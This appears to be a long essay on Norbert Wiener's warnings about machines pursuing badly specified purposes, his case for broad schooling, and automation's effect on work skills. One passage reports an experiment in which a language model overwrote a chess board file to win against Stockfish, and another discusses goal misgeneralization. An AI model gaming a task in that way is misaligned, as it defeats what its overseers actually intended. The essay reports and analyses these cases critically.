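His gravest example was nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to use a war game. If the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country. He was still worrying about this in February 1964, a few weeks before he died. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said that the automaton may give you what you ask for, but "it won't tell you what to ask for". He wanted machines to show what would happen if someone pressed the button in many different circumstances, and when not to press it, so that people would still make the decision but with better information.

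Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, treats the 1960 paper as the symbolic start of a new way of thinking about people and machines. The 1960 paper's moral was already more than ten years old, but in 1949 Wiener had been guessing about learning machines, and by 1960 he could cite an existing one.

### A bottle factory in numbers

In Wiener's most ordinary example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production. The unsold stock could bankrupt him before he learns he should have stopped six months earlier.

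Wiener gave no figures, but simple ones show the problem. Suppose each bottle costs 6 cents to make and sells for 10 cents, customers buy at most 1,000 a day, and unsold bottles are worthless. The machine is scored on the number of bottles it makes, but the owner wants profit.

| Bottles made per day | Machine's score | Owner's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | $20 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $40 |
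| 2,000 | 2,000 | −$20 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | −$80 |

Up to 1,000 bottles, the score and the profit rise together, so an owner who tests the machine at low output will find nothing wrong. Above 1,000, the score keeps rising while the profit falls. If the factory can make 3,000 bottles a day, the machine will make 3,000. By the time the owner looks into the warehouse, the mistake in the program will have cost $560 if a week has passed, or $14,400 if 180 days have.

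He could tell the machine to maximise sales instead, but it might then sell 3,000 bottles a day at 4 cents each and lose $60. If he tells it to maximise profit, it might make the glass so thin that bottles break in customers' hands. He can add a rule against each outcome, but only after he has thought of it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the general point that any simple measure of a complex aim leaves out many unstated constraints.

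People do the same thing without any computer. Britain's National Health Service once required hospitals to see emergency patients within four hours of arrival. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes how ambulances then waited outside for hours so that the clock would not start. Wiener thought that bureaus, armies and corporations could also be machines, made of flesh and blood, and just as dangerous when people asked them for the wrong thing.

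### Samuel's reply

Samuel objected to Wiener's use of his program, and *Science* published his rebuttal on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie". It has no will, and unless it malfunctions, it puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from these by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

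Samuel held to this view for the rest of Wiener's life and beyond. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In 1964 he told *Fortune* that his program beat him because of its memory, accuracy and speed, and that it had no knowledge that a person could not have. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports that Samuel expected machines one day to modify their own rules and even design other machines, but only after people had shown them how.

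Samuel was right that a machine needs no will of its own. Neither the bottle factory nor the checkers program has one, and Wiener's comparisons to genies and clever slaves confused the matter. Samuel was also right that the goal comes from people, and Wiener agreed with him about this more than their quarrel suggests. Samuel (1981) pointed out in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* that Wiener had described the machine's dangers in 1952 as merely those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

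But it does not follow that people are safe. A person can give an instruction without foreseeing the result, and the harm arises from what Samuel called subsidiary intentions. Making 2,000 unsaleable bottles a day follows from the owner's instruction to make as many as possible. Samuel's own experience is evidence against him here, since he programmed a method for adjusting weights and got a player that could beat him. Wiener overstated the other side when he wrote that such programs escape their makers' "completely effective control", because Samuel could switch his program off whenever he liked, even though he could not predict its moves.

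Samuel allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently of people. Researchers were already building small networks that imitated nerve cells and strengthened their own connections when a response succeeded. Samuel thought a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck estimated that the parts would cost over $1 quintillion, at 5 cents for each cell and 1 cent for each connection. That total is wrong, because Burck gives the brain ten billion cells with about a hundred connections each, which would cost $10.5 billion at those prices, less than half the cost of the Apollo programme.

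Today's language models developed from those networks, although they are not copies of a brain. People choose the training method and the data, but nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows. In 1981 Samuel called Wiener's later worries "an almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified". His verdict was fair for the computers of 1981, most of which stored records and followed explicit programs, but it applies poorly to machines that learn nearly everything they do.

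Learning also complicates Wiener's advice to get the purpose right beforehand. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed with several working systems that a program can learn the wrong goal even when its designers have specified the right one. Suppose the bottle maker correctly rewards his machine for profit, but trains it during a boom when every bottle sells. Running at full capacity earns the highest reward every day, so the machine may learn only to do that, and it may carry on when sales collapse. This is closer to Wiener's genie, which learns and then makes decisions its owner would not have made, than to the monkey's paw, where the mistake was in the instruction.

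### Wiener and AI alignment

Researchers now call this subject "alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the best-known AI textbook, has done much to make the 1960 paper part of it. He quoted its sentence about purposes in an essay for OpenMind, and his lecture slides set it beside the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Russell's version uses an ellipsis in place of Wiener's explanation that the machine acts too fast for people to intervene. Wiener applied the sentence to machines that people could not correct in time, but the shortened version reads like a rule for all powerful machines.

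In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that AI has always followed a standard model in which designers give a system a fixed, known objective. He argues that this model will fail more and more often in real use because nobody can specify objectives completely. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about the true objective, which gives them a reason to consult people.

Suppose the machine in the bottle factory calculates a 60 per cent chance that an extra shift would gain its owner $40 and a 40 per cent chance that it would lose him $80. Starting the shift without asking is worth 0.6 × $40 − 0.4 × $80 = −$8. Asking first is worth 0.6 × $40 = $24, because the owner will say no if the shift would lose him money. Even if the machine is 90 per cent sure of the gain, asking is worth $36 and going ahead only $28. A machine that is certain of its objective, the kind Wiener feared, gains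 nothing by asking.

The calculation assumes that the owner answers in time and knows what he wants. Wiener doubted that people would always be quick enough. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), adds that people's intentions may be faulty even when clearly expressed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that some mismatch between human goals and the algorithm's objective is inevitable, because a learning algorithm needs an explicit mathematical objective and nobody knows how to turn human goals into one without losing something.

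In February 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, published an experiment close to Wiener's concerns. It gave language models access to a computer's command line and told them to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 45 of 122 attempts and won seven times that way. In one game, its written reasoning included the point that the task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly. It then overwrote the file that recorded the board to give itself a winning position, and Stockfish resigned.

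The researchers had not suggested cheating, but they had not built the rules of chess into the task as constraints either. The model turned from playing chess to editing files, much as Wiener said a chess machine might. The researchers had also picked an opponent that the model could not beat without cheating, so the result provides little evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary work.

### Know-how and know-what

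Wiener thought that Americans were badly prepared to choose purposes for machines. Since the atomic bomb, the newspapers had boasted of American "know-how". He wrote that the country had too little "know-what", the ability to decide "what our purposes are to be". His example was a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano. Within a week or two it was clear that the man was interested in the mechanism and not particularly in the music. Wiener thought this attitude admirable in a schoolboy but worrying in somebody on whom the country's culture depended. He offered little evidence beyond this anecdote, which is weak support for a claim about a whole country.

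Wiener's remedy came partly from a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, who had reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948. Dubarle imagined a machine that would govern by predicting how people behave, and suggested that the teams creating cybernetics recruit serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher. Wiener agreed, and wrote that anyone who meant to control people had to know what human purposes were and why he wanted the control.

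In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener argued that as engineers became better able to achieve human purposes, they had to get used to formulating those purposes. A partial view of what people want had been fairly harmless in the past only because engineers had limited power to act on it. He attacked "gadget worshipers", who admired machines for being free of human limitations and perhaps also hoped to escape blame for bad decisions by leaving them to a device. He warned that machines would not free people from thinking, because somebody has to design a goal-seeking machine to seek the right goal. When U.S. News & World Report asked whether people were using computers intelligently, he said that they did so in 10 per cent of cases, and that in many of the others they were using the machine "to buy intelligence that isn't there".

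Wiener argued that if machines supply more of the know-how, people will have to supply the know-what. He wanted to leave to the computer what it did well and to people what they did well, especially work with vague ideas. This argument is easily extended to say that schools should spend less time on technique and more on history, literature and philosophy, but Wiener did not draw that conclusion in these passages. His case for broad schooling rests mainly on other grounds.

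Wiener thought Americans lacked the tragic sense of life that the Greeks had and that children can pick up in a simple form from fairy tales about wishes. This supports reading Aeschylus, whom he cited, but it fits rather badly with the call for anthropologists. In his 1949 essay he had rated folk tales "far beyond the books of our sociologists".

### Broad study and judgment about ends

Dubarle's proposal suggests an objection to the argument about schools, which is that engineers need not study philosophy if their team can hire a philosopher. In the bottle factory, the warehouse foreman would notice the mistake long before someone with a literary education did. Seeing what a target leaves out often takes close knowledge of the work, which specialised training provides.

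Wiener would probably answer that somebody still has to decide whom to consult and whether to listen. He held that a person who leaves a choice to a machine remains responsible for it, and the same is surely true of leaving it to an expert. Voters and managers also choose purposes in fields where they have no training. This is a good reason to want judgment about purposes to be widespread, but it does not show that broad courses produce that judgment.

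There is little evidence that a broad education helps people choose better purposes. Psychologists have often used the Defining Issues Test, which James Rest devised in the 1970s, to measure how people reason about moral dilemmas. Scores usually rise during college, and Steven McNeel found in 1994 that they rose more at liberal arts colleges than at universities. But students choose their colleges, so the difference may partly reflect who enrolls. The test also measures how students justify a decision, so those whose scores rise may only have learned to give better reasons for the same bad purpose.

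Professional philosophers are a harder test, since they have had more of this kind of study than anyone. In a survey of American professors published in 2014 by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, 60 per cent of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten some at their last evening meal, compared with 45 per cent of the professors outside philosophy, and the difference was not statistically significant. A broad education also does not prevent the mistake Wiener feared most. Robert McNamara studied philosophy and economics at Berkeley, but as secretary of defense he oversaw the Vietnam War, in which the army measured its progress by counting enemy dead.

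In a more encouraging experiment, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer randomly assigned students in large philosophy classes to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving, then looked at what they bought on campus. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the group that had discussed it and stayed at 52 per cent in the other. So a single class can change what people aim at, at least for a while. But one well-argued lesson on one subject is not a broad education, and purchase records can't show whether the students' new purpose was better than the old one.

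## Wiener's case for broad schooling

Wiener argued for broad schooling in passing, in books about machines and communication, in a lecture at a small college in Indiana and in a manuscript he left unpublished. He never wrote a book or a plan about education. He gave four main reasons for breadth. Human bodies and brains are suited to long and varied learning. Demanding general schooling once prepared people for original work. Discoveries often lie between established fields. A democracy suffers if its specialists have nothing to spare for public affairs. These reasons call for different kinds of breadth, so someone who accepts one may reject the others.

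### Ants and people

In the third chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener compared people with ants to attack the wish of some admirers of efficiency to give each person a fixed function from childhood. He had in mind the businessman who surrounds himself with yes-men, and the head of a big laboratory who hands each subordinate one problem and resents any thought he gives to its wider relevance. Wiener argued that a whole society run this way would be a fascist state, with people conditioned from birth for their occupations as ants are.

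He then explained from anatomy why this arrangement suits ants. An ant's skeleton is a hard outer shell that cannot grow, so the young insect has to shed it and make another. Between larva and adult it also rebuilds much of its body, including its nervous system, and Wiener thought that little memory could survive this. Breathing limits the ant's size, because air reaches an insect's tissues by diffusing along narrow tubes, and the time this takes grows with the square of the tube's length. A small body has no room for a large nervous system. The adult ant therefore has to behave correctly almost from the start, and Wiener compared it to a computer that follows tapes prepared in advance.

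Wiener argued that people are built to spend much of their lives learning. A mouse lives about three years and starts breeding at three months, a twelfth of the way through its life. A human being reaches puberty after about a fifth of a normal life, and education for what Wiener called the higher walks of life went on until about thirty. He put that at 40 per cent of a lifetime, which assumes that people live to 75. He thought that making a person repeat the same functions wastes nearly everything that person can do, and that the result "will not even be a good ant". He also thought it would make the human race less likely to survive, because people restricted to one function cannot adapt when conditions change.

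Ants are less rigid than Wiener believed. Many workers nurse the young first and forage when they are older, and they learn routes as they go. Memory can also survive metamorphosis, which Wiener had thought possible to a small extent. In 2008 biologists at Georgetown University reported that many moths avoided a smell that had been paired with electric shocks when they were caterpillars. Wiener's comparison still holds, because people learn far more than ants do.

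The step from biology to schooling is weaker. A long childhood gives people time to learn, but they could spend all of it on one skill, such as the violin. Most people also didn't study until thirty. The typical American adult in 1950 had about nine years of schooling, so Wiener was describing people like doctors and professors. His comparison supports a narrower claim, that nobody should fix a person's function for life. But a country could respect that by helping people train for a second trade at forty, without teaching them history or philosophy.

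Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that ten men who divided up the work of making pins could turn out 48,000 a day, while a man working alone might not make twenty. But he also thought that a worker who spent his life on a few simple operations would become as stupid as a person can be, and he wanted the public to pay for basic schooling to prevent it. Wiener could hope, as Smith could not, that machines would do the simple operations. In the 1950 edition he wrote that a repetitive factory task used less than a millionth of a worker's brain and was almost as degrading as being chained to an oar. On this view automation could free people from work that wasted their abilities, but they would still need a way to live without the wages.

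### Formal degrees and thin work

In the eighth chapter, Wiener begins his argument about originality with the cost of communication. Presses had once been cheap enough for a country editor to print his own opinions on world affairs. By the 1950s, making a film cost so much that its producer had to worry chiefly about putting people off. Wiener compared the result to bakery white bread, made to keep well and sell. He thought education was also damaging creative work from within.

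Wiener wrote that a young man who wanted to enter the creative arts had once either started directly or prepared himself by "a general schooling", which might have nothing to do with his later work but was "a searching discipline of his abilities and taste". He thought both routes were closing. The repertory theatres had almost disappeared, so would-be actors took university courses in acting, and young writers who could not compete with syndicated material took courses in writing. Schools cared more about formal classroom discipline than about learning something thoroughly. The doctorate, a legitimate preparation for scientific specialists, was becoming the model for training in every field.

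Universities then had to find topics for large numbers of students who had no question of their own. Wiener thought nine times out of ten there was no compelling reason to do the work. The results were mathematical papers that were "correct and elegant but without body or spirit", and first novels by people who wanted to be novelists but had nothing to say. He did not want to abolish the thesis, but he wanted it to be at least an attempt to begin vigorous creative work. He disagreed with some friends who held that it should be the greatest work of a scientist's life.

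His theory of messages makes this complaint more precise. A paper written only to earn a degree tends to contain what its readers already expected. By Wiener's measure of information, a finding they thought 90 per cent likely carries about 0.15 bits, while one they thought 10 per cent likely carries about 3.3, more than twenty times as much. However, a blunder can carry as much information as a discovery by this measure, because both are improbable.

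Wiener wanted scholars to have discipline as well as freedom. In the early 1950s he gave a short radio talk, titled *Scholar from Childhood*, for Edward R. Murrow's series *This I Believe*. He claimed the right to hold wrong ideas, because he could satisfy himself that they were wrong only if he was free to hold them. He also described the "iron intellectual discipline" he had learned from his father, which made him tear up faulty work without mercy. He compared the scholar in a large research organisation to a Strasbourg goose, nailed to the floor of its coop and crammed with information until its brain, rather than its liver, became a commercial product. The same objection would apply to a curriculum that simply added more facts.

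Wiener offered no figures for the decline in originality. American universities awarded about 3,300 doctorates in 1940 and 6,400 in 1950, but an increase in weak theses need not reduce the number of good ones. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure something close to originality. They counted a paper as disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the work it had built on. The average disruptiveness score fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010, and they linked the fall to scientists' use of a narrower range of earlier work. The next year, Vincent Holst and colleagues traced much of the decline to database records with missing reference lists. Even if originality did decline, that would not show that schooling was the cause.

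### The no-man's-land between fields

Wiener learned the value of crossing fields at the monthly dinner meetings that Arturo Rosenblueth held at Harvard Medical School until 1944. After the meal, someone read a paper and the others criticised it, good-naturedly but unsparingly. Manuel Sandoval Vallarta, a physicist and former student of Wiener's, used to bring colleagues from MIT, and Wiener first met Rosenblueth there. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) wrote that the two had long believed the most fruitful areas of science were the neglected ones between established fields.

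Specialists neglected these areas because each thought the next subject belonged to a colleague three doors down the corridor. So researchers in pure mathematics, statistics, electrical engineering and neurophysiology did the same work three or four times under different names. Other work was delayed for lack of results that were already classics in a neighboring field.

Rosenblueth wanted a team of specialists who each had a sound knowledge of their neighbours' fields. The mathematician would not need to be able to carry out an experiment in physiology, but he would have to understand one, criticise it and suggest another. If a problem in physiology is essentially mathematical, ten physiologists who know no mathematics will get no further than one. Adding a mathematician does not help if neither side knows anything about the other's subject, because the physiologists cannot state the problem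 usefully and the mathematician cannot explain the answer.

Wiener had a good example from his own work. He and Julian Bigelow knew that an over-corrected gun swings back and forth. If the nervous system also used feedback, they reasoned, some patients' hands should swing the same way when they reached for a pencil. They knew of no disease with this effect, so they asked Rosenblueth, who answered at once that doctors called it purpose tremor and often saw it after injuries to the cerebellum. Neurologists had not thought of it as a fault in a feedback system.

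In the seventh chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener relaxed the requirement. He wrote that contact between two scientists is fertile if at least one of them has gone far enough into the other's field to absorb his ideas. Five people from five fields make ten pairs. If each person learns two of the others' fields, and no two people learn each other's, every pair will include someone who can follow the other, and nobody has to master all five fields. But eleven people make 55 pairs, so each would have to learn five extra fields, which is more than most people could manage. The plan therefore suits a small group much better than the large laboratories that Wiener disliked.

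Rosenblueth's team partly answers the objection that deep research needs specialisation, because everyone on it would have been a specialist. It does not answer the objection that broad study takes time. The economist Benjamin Jones argues that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. He found in American patent records that inventors were starting later, specialising more and working in larger teams. A student who spends a year on a neighbouring subject takes a year longer to reach the frontier of his own.

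In 2013 Brian Uzzi and colleagues provided some evidence that limited borrowing from other fields is worthwhile. They examined which journals were cited together in 17.9 million scientific papers. Papers that mostly combined familiar sources but included a few unusual pairings had about a 9 per cent chance of being among the most cited 5 per cent, nearly twice the ordinary rate. Papers with unusual pairings throughout had no such advantage. This fits the specialist who knows a neighbouring field well better than it fits the polymath. But citations measure attention, and an author may have learned of the unusual source from a colleague rather than a course.

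This argument is also mainly for breadth within the sciences. A physiologist who learned mathematics would have satisfied Rosenblueth without reading any of Harvard's "Great Texts of Literature".

### A book about inventors

Wiener returned to the subject of discovery in a short popular book that Jason Epstein, an editor at Doubleday, had asked him to write. Davis (1995) writes in *Modesty Is Not a Virtue* that Wiener finished the manuscript by June 1954, lost interest and gave back his advance. Helen Samuels, an MIT archivist, found the manuscript years after his death, and MIT Press published it as *Invention* (Wiener, 1993). According to the publisher's summary, Wiener argues that truly original ideas cannot be produced on an assembly line, that their effects may appear only much later and far away, and that society does best to let the best minds pursue what interests them most.

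Philip Davis, a mathematician who had taken one of Wiener's courses, found the book fascinating but unfocused. In it, Wiener attacked expensive laboratories and defended Oliver Heaviside, an English physicist who he thought had lost money and fame to Michael Pupin and the telephone company AT&T. Davis was struck most by how often Wiener returned to the individual. Wiener called the products of genius "acts of Grace" and developed no general theory of how a society produces inventions.

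That is hard to reconcile with a case for broad schooling. If genius is an act of grace, no course of study can produce it, and a school can at most avoid crushing it. Wiener might have answered that an inventor still must know enough to recognise a good problem. But his advice about the best minds concerns only a few people, most of whom have already finished school.

### The Wabash address

Wiener made his argument about citizenship in a lecture at Wabash College in Indiana, which Time reported the following week. The exact date is uncertain, but the middle or late 1950s is most likely. Time described him as a professor at MIT, a post he held until 1960, and he spoke of young people joining the design of translating machines, which very few people worked on before IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated one in January 1954. The *Bibliography of Norbert Wiener* lists no published text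 of the lecture among his works of that decade.

Wiener began by saying that before the Second World War, the core of American science had been the scholar who worked alone and shared his results by choice. Radar and the atomic bomb had to be ready quickly, so administrators brought in every young man they could find. Many of these recruits could not yet work independently, and much of the work was secret, so the administrators divided it into small pieces. The individual scientist no longer knew the whole problem, and his superiors often discouraged him from asking about it. Companies kept secrets in the same way to stay ahead of their competitors. By the time of the lecture, Wiener said, people valued a scientist by how much money he spent.

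Wiener complained that universities were producing physicists who knew no chemistry and physiologists who knew no biology, and were beginning to produce physicists who knew no physics. The last group went straight to quantum theory without a good grounding in classical mechanics or optics, where many of the same problems occur in a simpler form. For instance, a guitar string can vibrate only in whole numbers of half-waves, because its ends are fixed. The same mathematics explains why an electron confined to a small space can have only certain energies, so a student who understands the string will find the electron much easier to understand.

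The historian David Kaiser later found support for part of this. He compared notes from American graduate courses in quantum mechanics in the 1950s, when the number of physics students was rising fast. In large classes, teachers spent less time on what the theory meant and more on standard calculations. Kaiser's evidence concerns the interpretation of quantum mechanics, not classical mechanics, but it suggests that training physicists in large numbers narrowed what they learned.

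Wiener's other example, machine translation, has held up less well. He said that many of the young people designing translating machines were "grossly ignorant of the facts of language". He had doubted such machines since 1947, when Warren Weaver suggested the idea and he replied that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague. For the next forty years, researchers who wrote grammatical rules into their programs made slow progress. Then a group at IBM, using very little linguistics, had a computer learn which words tended to correspond from the English and French records of the Canadian parliament. The group's leader, Frederick Jelinek, used to joke that his speech recogniser got better whenever he fired a linguist. Today's language models translate well without being given rules of grammar.

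Knowing the facts of language therefore mattered less than Wiener expected. But Jelinek had trained in information theory, the science of messages that Wiener had helped to found, and his group treated a French sentence as an English one that had passed through a noisy channel. They succeeded by applying a method from one field to another, as Wiener had recommended in *Cybernetics*.

According to Time, Wiener ended by arguing that broad schooling mattered for democracy. A country that relied on quickly trained specialists would have to get its thoughtfulness from people with barely enough background for their "controlled, supervised routine work", who would have "nothing left to spare for their duties as citizens". The Harvard Committee had also defended breadth for the sake of citizens, but mainly so that ordinary people could judge the experts, whereas Wiener was worried about the experts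 themselves.

Wiener seems to have meant that specialists lacked the background for public questions, though "nothing left to spare" could also mean that they were tired. Shorter hours would help only with tiredness. Some scientists of his own generation were a counterexample: they had worked on small, secret pieces of the atomic bomb, yet in 1945 they organised and successfully lobbied Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control. Wiener could have replied that their leaders were older men with a wide education, and that he was talking about the recruits.

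Later evidence on citizens is suggestive at best. In 2005 the political scientist Sunshine Hillygus found that American graduates who had taken more social science courses were more active in politics afterwards. But students who already care about politics are more likely to choose such courses, and being active in politics doesn't show that someone thinks well about it.

### A prodigy's advice

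Wiener's schooling was so unusual that readers may suspect him of generalising from it. His father, Leo, told a magazine in 1911 that his children had no special gifts and knew more than others only because he had trained them differently, implying that the same training would work for other children. Norbert hated this claim and complained in *Ex-Prodigy* that it gave his father the credit for his successes but left him the blame for his failures. His algebra lessons were pleasant until his first mistake, when the loving father turned into "the avenger of the blood". Norbert also gave part of the credit to his own nature, writing in his autobiography that he had become a scholar equally through an "internal destiny".

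The encyclopedia entry *Wiener, Norbert* notes that Wiener, for all his early promise, matured as a mathematician "rather slowly". IEEE Technology and Society Magazine adds that Bertrand Russell sent him to study with John Dewey. His false start in zoology may have helped later, when he needed to talk to physiologists. But one career can prove little. William James Sidis, another prodigy, entered Harvard in 1909, the same year as Wiener, and was even younger. He too had an ambitious father and very wide learning, but he spent much of his adult life in low-paid clerical jobs.

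The suspicion applies to some of Wiener's reasons more than others. His comparison with ants concerns the whole species, and his point about citizenship covers everybody in a democracy. His remarks on originality are more open to it, because he thought that artists and scientists should want to create so badly that they would pay for the chance. Few students have the money to act on that attitude, and a system that has to educate millions cannot be built on it.

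There is some evidence that the most successful scientists often study several fields early on. In 2022 Arne Güllich, Brooke Macnamara and David Hambrick reported that Nobel laureates had studied or worked in more disciplines than winners of national prizes, and had made slower progress at first. Thomas Cech, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who attended a small liberal arts college, calculated in 1999 that such colleges taught about 8 per cent of students at four-year institutions but had educated 17 per cent of those who went on to doctorates in science. Wabash College claims that its graduates credit the humanities and social sciences with teaching them to think as scientists, but the college has an interest in promoting the kind of education it sells. None of these comparisons shows what caused the success. Able students may choose small colleges, and restless people may be more likely both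 to change subjects and to make discoveries.

### Engineers and Sputnik

Wiener was interested in engineers' schooling well before the war. "The Decline of Cookbook Engineering" appeared in the 1938 volume of MIT's *Technology Review*, which also carried his review of Lancelot Hogben's *Science for the Citizen*, a long popular introduction to science. "Cookbook engineering" presumably means looking up a formula as a cook would a recipe. If so, he was thinking about routine methods eleven years before the complaint in MIT's survey that students could graduate by applying them. The title alone is weak evidence, though, and "decline" suggests that he thought the practice was already dying out.

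The *Bibliography of Norbert Wiener* also lists a three-page piece, "The Role of the Mathematician in a Materialistic Culture", from a conference held on 6 to 9 October 1957 at Arden House, Columbia University's centre outside New York. The conference concerned Columbia's Combined Plan, under which students spent three years at a liberal arts college and two at Columbia's engineering school and took a degree from each. The plan offered engineers a broader education by adding a year to their studies. Wiener's title refers to culture and not to the curriculum, so his presence at the conference does not show that he endorsed the plan.

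The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, two days before the conference opened. Americans were already worried about Soviet science. In 1955 Nicholas DeWitt, a Harvard researcher, had reported that Soviet institutes were graduating more than twice as many engineers a year as American colleges. Sputnik made the worry urgent. President Eisenhower warned in November that the Soviet Union had more scientists and engineers than the United States and was training new ones much faster. He added that the country would need "not only Einsteins and Steinmetzes, but Washingtons, and Emersons".

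Congress responded with the National Defense Education Act, which Eisenhower signed in September 1958. The act stated that too few Americans were learning science, mathematics and modern languages or training in technology, and it authorised about $1 billion over four years to correct this. The money paid for student loans, school laboratories, tests to find able children, 5,500 graduate fellowships and vocational courses for technicians. The programme was not only for specialists, since it supported languages and gave some fellowships to humanities students. But Congress justified all of this spending on grounds of national security, which were very different from Wiener's reasons.

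Those who wanted more specialists had a good case. Building a rocket takes people who understand fuel pumps and guidance in great detail, and a government that wants one soon cannot wait for each of them to study the others' fields. By Wiener's own account, the method he disliked had produced radar and the bomb in a few years during the war. He complained that administrators had kept this emergency method after the war ended.

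The Soviet system shows where that could lead. It trained engineers in hundreds of specialities, and the historian Loren Graham recalled meeting a woman in Moscow who described herself as a ball-bearing engineer for paper mills. When he suggested that she must be a mechanical engineer, she said no and repeated the title. In *The Ghost of the Executed Engineer* (1993), Graham argued that such people built enormous dams and steelworks without being able to ask whether they made economic sense or how they would affect people nearby. Soviet planners had other reasons for wasteful projects, and engineers who objected risked much more than their jobs. Still, having twice as many engineers did not give the country better factories.

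Americans also misjudged how many specialists they would need. By 1971, after cuts in defence and space spending, about a thousand physicists looking for work registered at a meeting of their society, where employers offered 53 jobs.

### Breadth and jobs

Wiener did not use the phrase "general education" in any of these arguments, although Harvard and MIT had both made it familiar. He wrote of "a general schooling", and Time paraphrased him at Wabash as wanting scientists with the broadest possible cultural background. The universities' committees used "general education" to mean a set of courses that every student would take. Wiener seldom mentioned courses, and his examples are mostly scholars, inventors and artists.

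Wiener did not offer broad schooling as protection against unemployment either. The adaptability he praised in his third chapter is that of the human species, whose survival he feared for. In his chapter on the automatic factory, he predicted mass unemployment but recommended no schooling for the people who would lose their jobs. He wanted broader training for union officials so that they could understand what was coming, but this would have helped their members only if it led to better policies. The Harvard and MIT committees, not Wiener, had linked broad schooling to employment.

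Later readers who credit Wiener with this idea have to add their own assumption that people who can learn many things will find new work when machines take over the old. *Cybernetics* gives a reason to doubt that assumption. If machines undercut the average person at everything, being average at several things will not help. Wiener thought some scientists and administrators might escape, but he distinguished them by their skill rather than their breadth.

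## Whether automation raises or lowers the skill that work needs

Wiener expected highly skilled scientists and administrators to keep their value longest. But automation also changes which skills employers want, and it can move skill from one group of workers to another. Wiener saw such a shift among the people who designed machinery. No simple mathematics described the shafts and belts of the old mills, so millwrights and other craftsmen relied on ingenuity to make them work. Electrical connections are much easier to calculate. Once engineers could use motors and vacuum tubes, he wrote, the design of machines passed from the "skilled shopworker" to the "research-laboratory man".

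He expected a few specialists to do the automatic factory's taping, or programming, too. Changes like these redistribute skill and may raise or lower the average. Suppose a plant replaces 100 machinists, who each trained for four years, with five programmers who trained for six years and 45 operators who trained for four months. The programmers have more training than anyone had before, but the average has fallen from four years to about eleven months. People often disagree about how automation affects skill because some are looking at the programmers and others at the operators.

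### Bright's thirteen plants

American officials tended to look at the whole workforce. Wolfbein (1962), who directed the Labor Department's Office of Automation and Manpower, argued that automation seemed to have sped up the growth of skilled white-collar work. Unskilled and semi-skilled workers, meanwhile, made up a disproportionate share of the long-term unemployed.

James Bright of the Harvard Business School had studied factories and reached a different conclusion. From 1954 he examined thirteen of the most advanced production systems in operation, including Ford's engine plant in Cleveland, a bakery, a small oil refinery, a fertiliser works and a coal mine. He published the results in a book, *Automation and Management*, and addressed the question for managers in an article, *Does automation raise skill requirements?* (Bright, 1958).

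Bright ranked machinery on seventeen levels, from the bare hand to machines that correct their own work. For each level he judged how much dexterity, attention, knowledge and decision-making the operator still had to contribute. Harry Braverman reproduced Bright's charts in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), and the table condenses them.

| Levels | Control of the machine | Skill the operator needs |
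|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The worker guides it | Rises |
| 5–8 | A mechanism guides it, but still depends on the worker | Falls overall, though some skills rise |
| 9–11 | The machine measures and signals what it needs | Mostly falls |
| 12–17 | The machine changes its own action | Falls sharply, in some respects to nothing |

Bright called this pattern a hump and illustrated it with a metalworker. When he works with a file, he needs manual skill. To guide a power tool himself, he must also know how to set and control it, so he has to become a machinist. When the machine guides its own cutter, he mostly loads it, starts it and inspects the results. When it also measures the work and corrects itself, he walks round checking for problems, like a watchman.

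The usual reply was that skilled workers had to maintain the equipment, but Bright found that this was true of only a few trades. One plant had 700 maintenance workers, of whom 80 were electricians, and its engineer needed only three or four competent electronics repairmen on each shift. At the most automatic small refinery in the country, maintenance workers were 21 per cent of the staff, compared with 50 to 60 per cent at conventional refineries.

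Bright had studied only thirteen plants, which he picked because they were advanced. But he tried out his conclusions on several hundred industrialists, and few of them disagreed except about maintenance. He warned employers that demanding more education than a job needed would raise their costs and disappoint workers. He repeated the warning in a 1966 study for the national commission on automation. The commission nevertheless recommended fourteen years of free schooling.

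### Braverman's divided machinist

Braverman had been a coppersmith before he went into publishing. He accepted Bright's findings but thought Bright had looked at them only as a manager would. He believed that employers under capitalism use machines to separate the planning of work from its execution, then keep the planning in the office and hire lower-paid workers for the rest.

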